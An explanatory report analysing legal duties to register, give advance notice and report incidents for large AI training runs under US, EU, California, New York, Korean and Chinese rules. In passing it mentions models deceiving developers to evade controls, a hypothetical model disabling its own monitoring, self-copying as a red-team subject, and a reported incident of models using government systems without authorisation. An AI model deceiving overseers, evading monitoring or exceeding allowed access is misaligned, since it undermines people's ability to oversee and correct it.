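# Mandatory registration and reporting for developers of large AI training runs: justification and limits

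## What registration and reporting duties are, and why they attach to training runs

Since 2023 the US federal government, the European Union, California and New York have each adopted rules for companies that build the largest AI models. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the federal rule on entering office in 2025. The rules require a company to identify itself to an authority, tell the authority or the public about its models, or report when something goes wrong. They apply mainly above a compute threshold, a set amount of computing used to train a model, and much of what they require is information.

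Under a registration duty, the state may fine a company for failing to file a form even if its model is safe, carefully tested and has hurt nobody. New York has enacted a very similar rule. From 1 January 2027, under the provision headed *Large frontier developer disclosure* on the New York State Senate's site, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and whose revenue, with affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement gives the company's identity and contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, information about its ownership. AI Law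 Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* puts the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day.

A compliance duty is a duty to file, record or disclose something, where a breach harms nobody by itself. Suppose two companies have identical models and identical safety tests, but only one files the required form. The public faces the same danger from both. The missing form matters only if something later goes wrong, an official would have used the form to respond, and that response would have helped. Any harm from the breach is therefore remote harm, meaning that it reaches its victims only through later events or other people's choices. This is why the duty needs a special defence, and the usual one is a preventive justification: imposing the duty on all developers averts some harm, even though a given breach causes none by itself.

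That defence of requiring a form would also support requiring one every month or every day, or from every student who rents a chip for an afternoon, since any of these might conceivably help prevent some harm. Anyone who justifies reporting as prevention therefore has to explain where that justification stops applying.

The puzzle is also harder for some duties than for others. A company that discovers an imminent threat to life and doesn't report it comes much closer to ordinary wrongdoing than one that lets its registration lapse, so it helps to consider the duties separately.

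### Five kinds of duty

Registration puts a developer or a model on an official list, with a name and a contact. New York's disclosure statement is mostly a form of registration. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners.

Advance notice means that a developer tells an authority about a training run before the run starts or before it passes a threshold. This is useful because officials learn of the model while they can still ask how the developer plans to test and guard it.

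A periodic report is due at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong. California requires large frontier developers to report to its Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, summarizing any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

An incident report is due within a set time after a defined event. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for employees of AI companies, lists the deadlines. California allows 15 days in most cases and 24 hours where the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, allows between two and 15 days depending on the harm. California also requires a report, even if nobody is harmed, when a model deceives its developer to get around the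 developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Publication differs from the other four duties in its audience. The company posts the information on its website, where customers, researchers, journalists and rivals can read it, and it can have an effect without any official acting on it. Because rivals can read it, publication duties usually let the company black out trade secrets and security details. Legislators still debate whether information should be published or reported in confidence. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became California's law, late amendments removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosures and required companies to send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services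 instead.

New York's maximum penalty for a large frontier developer that fails to publish, transmit or report as required is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

### Licences, audits and rules on how to build

None of the five duties lets an official stop a model. An authority could do so by refusing a licence, but it must accept a complete registration. New York's provision can look like a licence because it forbids a company to operate without filing. But the condition for operating is that the company file a statement and pay towards the office's costs, with no mention of approval. The office does decide what the statement must contain, so how far the provision differs from a licence in practice depends largely on how modestly the office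 uses that power.

In an audit, someone other than the developer checks whether what the developer has written is true and complete. Without one, the authority has only the developer's own account. Rules on how a model must be built go further, since they govern the work itself. California's legislature has considered all of these. Its earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety procedures before training, annual third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. The law firm ZwillGen points out that SB 53 left those requirements out. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 itself once contained an audit requirement, due to start in 2030, but amendments removed it. The committee says the amended bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A developer has to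 explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk.

Duties to inform and duties about how to build can overlap. California requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and then comply with it. The developer writes the framework and could have made it weaker, but Kodama and Chen note that a developer that breaks its own framework can face the same fine as one that never published. The European code combines the two kinds of duty more openly. It commits its signatories to report incidents, but also to bring in independent external evaluators for new frontier models (with an exception for models similar to ones already shown to be safe) and to secure their models against theft. An argument for requiring reports does not automatically justify those other commitments.

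### What a training run is

A large AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets these weights. Usually, the model predicts a piece of its training data, such as the next word of a text, and the computer measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The computer repeats this across an enormous body of text, using thousands of chips at once, for weeks or months. Anyone with a copy of the resulting file of weights and enough hardware can run the model, which is why several definitions of a reportable incident include theft of weights.

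Engineers call this main stage pre-training. They usually then fine-tune the model by adjusting it on narrower data or rewarding the answers that people prefer, which has traditionally taken far less computing. Using the finished model is called inference. One request takes little computing, but requests from hundreds of millions of users can together take more than training did.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros, which is ten times 10^25. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article first published in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In this analogy, the number of operations a chip can do per second is the car's speed.

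There is no agreed standard for what to count as training compute. According to the same article, most estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out trial runs and fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning, the generation of artificial training data and other work meant to improve the model before deployment. One model can therefore have two compute figures, and if a threshold falls between them, the choice of figure decides whether a duty applies.

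### Why the law looks at training

Lawmakers can also attach these duties to a model's release, its number of users or the harm it does, and they have used some of these triggers. Training has three practical advantages as a trigger.

The first reason is cost. Training at the largest scale requires specialised hardware in quantities that few organisations can afford, so a high threshold spares universities, small companies and hobbyists without exempting them by name. The cost of training is rising 3.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI.

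Few firms carry out training runs this large because they are so expensive. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models, from about a dozen developers, that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 operations. Only two of the models with a numerical estimate exceeded 10^26. An authority can keep a list that short with a small staff, but the list will grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, if trends continued.

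The last advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before a run begins, because it has to plan its chips and schedule. The model's abilities are harder to predict. More compute lowers a model's average prediction error quite smoothly, but particular skills can appear abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic in the development of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Smaller versions scored close to zero, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored, since a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct sum will show a leap even when the underlying improvement was gradual. Either way, a duty tied to compute can apply before a run begins, without waiting for a model whose abilities can be tested.

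Compute is still only a proxy for danger. The article recommends treating a threshold as a filter that prompts a closer look. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

### An illustrative run

A worked example makes the timing of the duties easier to follow. Take a company that trains a model on 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that the company gets 40 per cent of the peak. The cluster's working speed is then

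50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 operations a second,

or about 1.7 × 10^24 a day. The run passes 10^25, the European threshold, on day 6. It passes 10^26, the threshold in California and New York, on day 58. The company stops it on day 116, at 2 × 10^26.

The duties would fall at different points on this timeline. Registration on New York's model comes before day 1. So does advance notice, unless the rule is tied to a threshold, in which case notice comes before day 6 or day 58. A quarterly report would be due around day 90. If staff discovered a reportable incident on day 80, a 15-day limit would expire on day 95, with three weeks of training left. A report that the company must publish when it releases the model would come after day 116.

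The length of the run is ordinary, but the cluster is small by the standards of late 2026. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives a training time of 90 to 100 days for OpenAI's GPT-4. That model was released in 2023 and used roughly a tenth of the compute assumed here. Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip whose peak performance, at the numerical precision common in training, is close to the 10^15 assumed above, so Colossus 2 has about thirty times the capacity of the illustrative cluster. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, reached about 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 1 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Two years earlier, 50,000 H100s would have been half the capacity of the largest site on record.

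These figures are for whole data centres, and Epoch AI cautions that the largest data centre may not be the largest training cluster, since its owner may divide it among several jobs. But if a company used all of Colossus 2 for one run, at the same 40 per cent utilisation, the run would pass 10^26 operations in under two days. A notice due some days after the run crossed the threshold would then arrive when the run was well past it or already finished.

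The run's total is not extreme either. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest publicly known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, two and a half times the illustrative figure. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 use somewhere between 10^27 and 10^28 operations, though developers seldom publish the number.

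### Four views of the duties

Views on whether developers of large training runs should have to register and report fall roughly into four camps. The first holds that prevention justifies these duties, because officials cannot prevent a danger that only the developer can see. The second accepts prevention as a reason, but only within strict limits, because almost any demand for information could be defended the same way. The third thinks the staff time, exposed secrets and delayed work outweigh the added safety. The fourth thinks the duties are too weak, because a developer whose reports nobody checks can comply with the law and still be dangerous.

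## Advance notice of training runs in United States federal and European rules

The United States government began collecting reports on current and planned training runs in January 2024, and the European Union has required advance notice since August 2025. The two sets of rules differ in what triggers the duty, when notice is due, what it must contain, who receives it, who else may see it, and what happens to a company that doesn't comply.

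### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or had shown that they intended to. A foundation model is trained on broad data and has many different uses. The order counted one as dual-use if it had at least tens of billions of weights and was very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

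The order also set compute thresholds that would apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, but it was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. Biological models are usually much smaller than language models, so they would have fallen below the general threshold.

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power, even if they never trained a model on it. A cluster counted as large if it stood in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

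Model developers had more to report. They had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to state who owned and held the model weights, what they did to protect them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do dangerous things. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, the order specified the subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model copying itself.

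A separate provision directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. These reports would have given officials some information that did not depend on the developer's own account, but they would have covered only foreign customers.

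The order based its main reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President ensure American industry can supply the national defence. The act allows the President to demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. The government could therefore start collecting reports without waiting for Congress, though critics doubted that a law about military supply could authorise this duty.

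On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, best known for controlling exports, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to.

### The proposal for quarterly notice

In September 2024 the bureau proposed to replace the one-off survey with an ongoing reporting requirement (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, Federal Register, 2024). A company would have to notify the bureau if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to conduct one within six months. The bureau left the biological models to a separate survey.

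The proposal's trigger was simpler than the order's and covered "any AI model training run" above the threshold, whether or not the model was shown to be dangerous. The bureau also specified how to count operations. Chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, and the proposal counted each such step as two operations. Otherwise, a developer could have counted each step as one, halving its total and keeping a run of almost 2 × 10^26 operations below the threshold.

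The order referred to the computing power used to train a model, which suggests a running total. The proposal referred to a training run, which it defined as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, the two together exceed the threshold but neither does so alone, and the proposal does not specify whether to add them.

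For clusters, the bureau kept the threshold of 10^20 operations a second but raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits a second. It also dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so an owner could not have avoided the duty just by splitting a cluster between neighbouring buildings. The bureau required peak speed to be calculated "without sparsity", which excluded the doubled speed that chip makers often advertise but chips reach only when many of the numbers they handle are zero.

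Notices would be due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, and each would identify the runs and clusters planned for the following six months. The notice itself could be short, since its purpose was to prompt questions from the bureau, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to correct a filing the bureau found incomplete and seven days to answer any request for clarification, unless the bureau granted more time.

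The questions had to cover the subjects listed in the order, but the bureau could add others, so it is hard to tell from the text alone how much work the duty would involve. A developer might write the notice in an hour but need weeks to answer the questions, depending on how much the bureau asked.

A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this every quarter until it had done so seven times in a row. For almost two years after its last large run, a developer could therefore break the rule by forgetting to email a confirmation. The bureau said regular dates would give the government timely information while helping companies plan.

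The bureau would have received the notices and kept them confidential, so there would have been no public list of models. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to disclose such information unless the President decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. A file describing the security of every leading American model would be worth stealing. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and invited advice on how to collect and store it.

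In the 2024 Federal Register notice, the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them technology companies with ample resources, and that the total burden would be 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The estimate would have to be many times too low for staff time to be a serious burden on companies of this size. It does not include the harm from a leak or from delaying a run while staff answer questions.

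The proposed section set no penalty of its own, but the Defense Production Act makes it a crime to wilfully withhold a required report, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine is trivial for a company that can afford such a run, and equals ten days of New York's penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement. Any deterrence would have to come from the threat of prison and the publicity of a prosecution.

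### What officials were to do with the information

The bureau justified the proposal mainly by the needs of the defence industry. Officials needed to know how many companies could build these models to decide whether to stimulate more development. They needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment and secure enough to resist attack. The bureau also wanted to prepare in case foreign adversaries or terrorists used such models to develop weapons.

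Only part of the bureau's justification for the reporting duty is about preventing harm. The bureau said that officials who learned of a dangerous ability could invest in defences or make sure that safeguards against theft and misuse were in place. But the proposal gave them no new power to delay or change a training run. The industrial reasons would apply equally to a harmless model that the armed forces might find useful, so they can't justify limiting the duty to dangerous models.

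### The revocation and the proposal's present status

Executive Order 14148, which President Trump signed on 20 January 2025, rescinded Executive Order 14110 along with many other earlier orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some writers credit Executive Order 14179 instead, but the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) dates that order to 23 January, three days later. Executive Order 14179 told agencies to review what they had done under the rescinded order.

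The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but did not by itself withdraw the proposed rule, which cited the Defense Production Act as well as the order. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows that the department's spring 2025 agenda still had the rule at the final stage before adoption. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* (2026), a summary of a later agenda, does not include the rule among those pending, completed or withdrawn. That summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so the omission is weak evidence that the department has dropped the proposal. The rule's formal status is unclear, and there is little sign that anyone in the department is working on it.

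Federal policy has since turned to other stages of the model life cycle. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine certain advanced models before the companies release them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the examination takes place after the model has been trained. In September the White House announced another order and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

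The administration took a firmer line in October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had used government systems without authorisation. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, first reported that AI companies would have to disclose such incidents. The White House called this a national security obligation, but its statement specified no penalties, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The mandate covers only security incidents, so it does not require companies to report training runs in which none occur.

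### The European Union's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models most strictly when they are classified as having "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent, and it can change the threshold as technology develops.

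Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The quoted clause makes this a duty to give advance notice, because without it a developer could wait until its run had crossed the threshold. The Act's preamble explains that training takes considerable planning and that companies allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends whether the model will meet the condition.

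Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a provider should estimate its total training compute before it starts the main pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. A provider that expected to stay below the threshold but later extends its training has to notify the Commission when it learns that it will exceed the threshold.

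The guidelines describe two ways to make the estimate. One starts from the chips and the training time, as in the illustrative run. The other starts from the model. For the most common design, the total is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes in training. A model with 10^12 weights, trained on 3.3 × 10^13 tokens, would need

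6 × 10^12 × 3.3 × 10^13 ≈ 2 × 10^26 operations.

Providers may use either method if they judge the result accurate to within 30 per cent. That tolerance makes little difference to a company planning a run at twenty times the threshold, but if a company estimates 9 × 10^24, the true figure could be above the threshold.

Under the guidelines, a company that further trains another company's systemic-risk model also generally becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. It must then submit its own notification. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than that.

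The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which is much less than the American order required. When the case rests on compute, the company mainly has to estimate the compute and explain how it reached that estimate. Other duties that apply to the same class of model are more demanding. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

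A provider can use the notice to argue that its model should be left out of the class. It must show that, exceptionally, the model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a company that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a narrow model could submit test results showing that it performs well below the best models. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model stays in the class. The provider carries the burden of proof, which is reasonable because it has the model and the Commission doesn't. The right to rebut also makes the low threshold easier to defend, since a company whose model is included by mistake can contest the classification.

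Notices go to the Commission, whose AI Office handles them. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but the Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, so the public should eventually learn which models those are. The American proposal had no similar requirement.

The Commission may designate a model that it discovers for itself, so a company can't escape the class by staying silent. The Commission may also fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, far more than the American $10,000.

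The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's enforcement powers over these models until 2 August 2026, so a provider that failed to notify during the first year broke the law without risking a fine. Under those powers, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the market. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI in areas such as hiring and credit. The proposal left the 10^25 presumption and the two-week notice unchanged.

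These powers make it easier to argue that the European notice helps prevent harm than that the American one does. An official who receives the European notice knows which further duties apply, can ask whether the company is meeting them and can eventually keep the model off the market. But the strongest powers concern the sale of a model, and none lets officials halt a training run. The Act also regulates only the European market, so a developer that trains a model elsewhere and keeps it out of the Union altogether doesn't have to notify European officials, even if the danger is that someone will steal the weights.

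### The illustrative run under both sets of rules

Suppose the company in the earlier example intends to sell its model in Europe, settles its plan on 10 December 2026, and starts training on 1 March 2027. Suppose also that the American proposal is in force. The run passes 10^25 operations on 6 March and 10^26 on 27 April, and ends on 24 June.

| Date | Point in the run | What falls due |
|---|---|---|
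| 24 December 2026 | 67 days before the start | European notice, if the company knew from its plan that it would cross 10^25 |
| 15 January 2027 | 45 days before the start | First American notice |
| 14 February | 15 days before the start | Answers to the bureau, if it sent its questions on 15 January |
| 15 March | Day 15 | European notice, if the company made its estimate only on the first day of training |
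| 20 March | Day 20 | European notice, if the company had not foreseen the crossing on 6 March |
| 15 April | Day 46 | Second American notice |
| 15 July | 21 days after the end | Third American notice, covering the quarter in which the run ended |

The company would not have to give notice of its cluster under the American rules. Fifty thousand chips at 10^15 operations a second have a combined peak of 5 × 10^19, half the threshold of 10^20. Without the rule on sparsity, the doubled speed that manufacturers advertise would count, and the cluster would be exactly at the threshold. Colossus 2 has about fifteen times the threshold capacity.

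The European date varies by almost three months, depending on when the company "knows" it will cross the threshold. This company plans to use twenty times the threshold, which leaves little doubt, so the most natural reading of the rule gives a date of 24 December. But officials can't easily establish from outside when a company settled its plan, and a developer that wanted to delay notice could call its schedule provisional until training began.

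The American filing dates are fixed, which makes a late filing easy to spot, but a company that decides on a run between two dates can wait until the second to report it. If the company had settled its plan on 20 January instead, the European notice would have been due by 3 February, but the first American notice would not have been due until 15 April, with about 40 per cent of the run complete. In the worst case, a company decides on a run and starts it on 16 April, the day after a filing date, and the next notice is not due until 15 July, day 91 of the 116-day run.

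Larger clusters widen this gap. Using all of its chips, Colossus 2 could complete the same run in about four days, so a run that started on 16 April would end by 20 April, nearly three months before the notice. Even the European two-week deadline would fall after the run ended if it were counted from the first day of training. Both rules give advance warning only when companies plan well ahead. A developer that must first rent or build a cluster is likely to do so, but one that already owns the chips and can move them between jobs is less likely to.

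### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations but doesn't require notice of a training run. If an AI system's cumulative training compute reaches the threshold and the system meets further criteria set by the government, its operator must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and set up a way to respond to safety incidents. The operator must then submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The maximum administrative fine under the act is low, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and a company that neglects these safety duties can be fined only after it disobeys an order to correct the violation. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

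China's filing system concerns public release. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, if it offers the public in China a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. There is no compute threshold, so even a small chatbot may need a filing. The measures expressly exclude organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, so a company can train an enormous model for internal use without filing. The filing includes information about training, such as the sources of the data, but the regulator receives it when the company wants to launch. In practice companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before launching, which brings the system close to a licence.

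## Registration and incident reporting in state laws and pending federal bills

The 2024 federal proposal and the European two-week rule both require a developer to notify officials before a training run. The California and New York laws instead require developers to report certain dangerous incidents and summarise certain risks. New York's also requires large developers to register, but neither law requires notice of a training run. Illinois has since passed a similar law that adds outside audits.

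California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the findings that open California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), legislators made reporting compulsory because the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them give enough information or present it consistently. Prompt incident reports are meant to help the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if a model turns out to have abilities that threaten the public. The response is the weakest part of this preventive justification, because the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and may pass them on, but SB 53 gives it no power over a model.

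Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. In her memorandum, she objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, made the act similar to California's law and set its effective date at 1 January 2027.

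### Who the laws cover, and from when

Both laws define a frontier developer as someone who has trained "or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use the necessary computing power. A company therefore becomes a frontier developer on the first day of a run it intends to take past 10^26 operations, even if it has never finished a large model. In the illustrative run, that day is 1 March 2027, eight weeks before the run crosses the threshold.

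The drafting leaves some doubt about whether developers must report incidents that happen before a training run passes the threshold. Both laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and the duty to report incidents applies to a developer's frontier models. On day 30, the illustrative model has used only about 5 × 10^25. If a serious incident happened that day, the company could argue that it had no frontier model yet and so nothing to report. The argument isn't strong, because it would give the words about intention almost no effect, and a court would probably reject it.

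Both laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward the threshold. A model is therefore a frontier model under both laws even if it exceeds the threshold only when pre-training and fine-tuning are added together. The Commerce Department's proposal did not resolve that case.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, publish basic facts about a model when releasing it, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments, and New York also requires them to register. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research.

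New York's act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. In practice this excludes few companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. A company that trained a model in Texas and let only its own staff in Texas use it might fall outside New York's law.

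### Incident reports

California and New York use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four events:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in the circumstances described earlier.

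A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

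The duty to report the first three events arises only after harm has occurred, while the deception event can trigger a report earlier. Even if thieves copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, neither law would require the owner to report the theft until somebody was hurt. This threshold is odd if the purpose is prevention, because a warning is most useful between the theft and the first misuse.

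The two laws also count their reporting deadlines from different points. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. New York's act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, allows 72 hours from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The reasonable-belief trigger matters for deception, because a developer may know what a model did long before it decides whether the model was being deceptive. Suppose engineers find logs showing that a model disabled its own monitoring, and the company spends ten days debating whether it did so deceptively. In California the company could say that it discovered the incident only when the debate ended, while New York's 72 hours probably began when the engineers found the logs.

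New York keeps California's 24-hour deadline for reporting an imminent danger to life. In both states, the developer must report it to the appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than the office that handles ordinary reports.

An ordinary report is short. It gives the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but neither law requires it to. Most of the work is therefore in finding out what happened, which a careful company would do anyway.

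### Risk summaries and secrecy

The quarterly summaries concern models that a developer uses internally, including unreleased ones. A company might use such a model to write code or run experiments for months before the public hears of it. New York has copied California's requirement to send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer in California can choose a schedule other than quarterly by notifying the state's office in writing, while in New York the office must agree to the change.

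The word "any" weakens the duty, because a developer must summarise only the assessments it has made, and one that made none during the quarter would have nothing to send. The safety framework partly remedies this, since it must describe how the developer assesses and manages risk from internal use, and the developer must comply with it. A developer that committed to monthly assessments in its framework would break the law if it made none.

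Incident reports and summaries are exempt from both states' public records laws. California's legislators reasoned that releasing the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials may share incident reports with other parts of government, and New York expressly allows its office to share the summaries too. The public gets an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, starting on 1 January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. With perhaps a dozen companies filing, officials may struggle to say anything useful about an incident without revealing which company was involved.

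Neither state requires an audit, so officials depend heavily on the developer's own account. California's act, unlike New York's, gives them another source by protecting whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the state attorney general that the company has violated the act or that it poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. An employee who wins a lawsuit over retaliation may recover legal fees.

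### Fines apply only to large developers

Each state's attorney general may sue a large frontier developer that fails to file or publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to the maximums given earlier. Neither act lets private citizens sue over these violations.

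The clauses that set these fines cover only large frontier developers, although all frontier developers must report incidents. A start-up with revenue of $100 million that trains a model above 10^26 operations must report a critical safety incident within the same number of days as a large developer, but neither act sets a fine if it fails to do so. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, though they acknowledged in their findings that such companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risks. A duty without a fine still has some force, because most companies try to obey the law and the breach could be cited in a later lawsuit. But omitting the fine is an odd way to spare small companies, because those that obey the law still bear the burden of reporting.

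### New York's disclosure statement

California has no register of developers. New York's rests on the disclosure statement that section 1428 requires. The statement must give:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the addresses of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
- its owners;
- a first, second and third point of contact, the first of whom is responsible for receiving the government's inquiries.

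The ownership rules depend on the type of company. A private or closely held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of at least 50 per cent, and many have no such owner.

No item on this list describes a model, so a company could complete them all without revealing how many models it has, how much compute it used or whether it is training another model. The register gives the office someone to call, which is valuable in an emergency, but the section doesn't require that person to disclose anything about a training run. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details.

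The two-yearly renewal comes forward if the information in the statement changes materially, as well as when the model changes owners.

Large frontier developers also pay the full cost of administering the act, in "pro rata shares". The section doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of companies or something else. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten companies split the bill equally, each would pay $500,000. The $1,000 daily penalty for not filing would come to only $365,000 a year, but the office may also levy an amount equal to the unpaid share, so a company can't save money by staying off the register.

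The daily penalty requires notice and a hearing, and it also applies to a developer that files false information and doesn't correct it. It is in addition to any other penalty under the act. A disclosure statement arguably counts as a document that the act requires a developer to "transmit". If so, the attorney general could also seek up to $1 million for a missing statement, a sum the daily penalty alone would take 1,000 days to reach.

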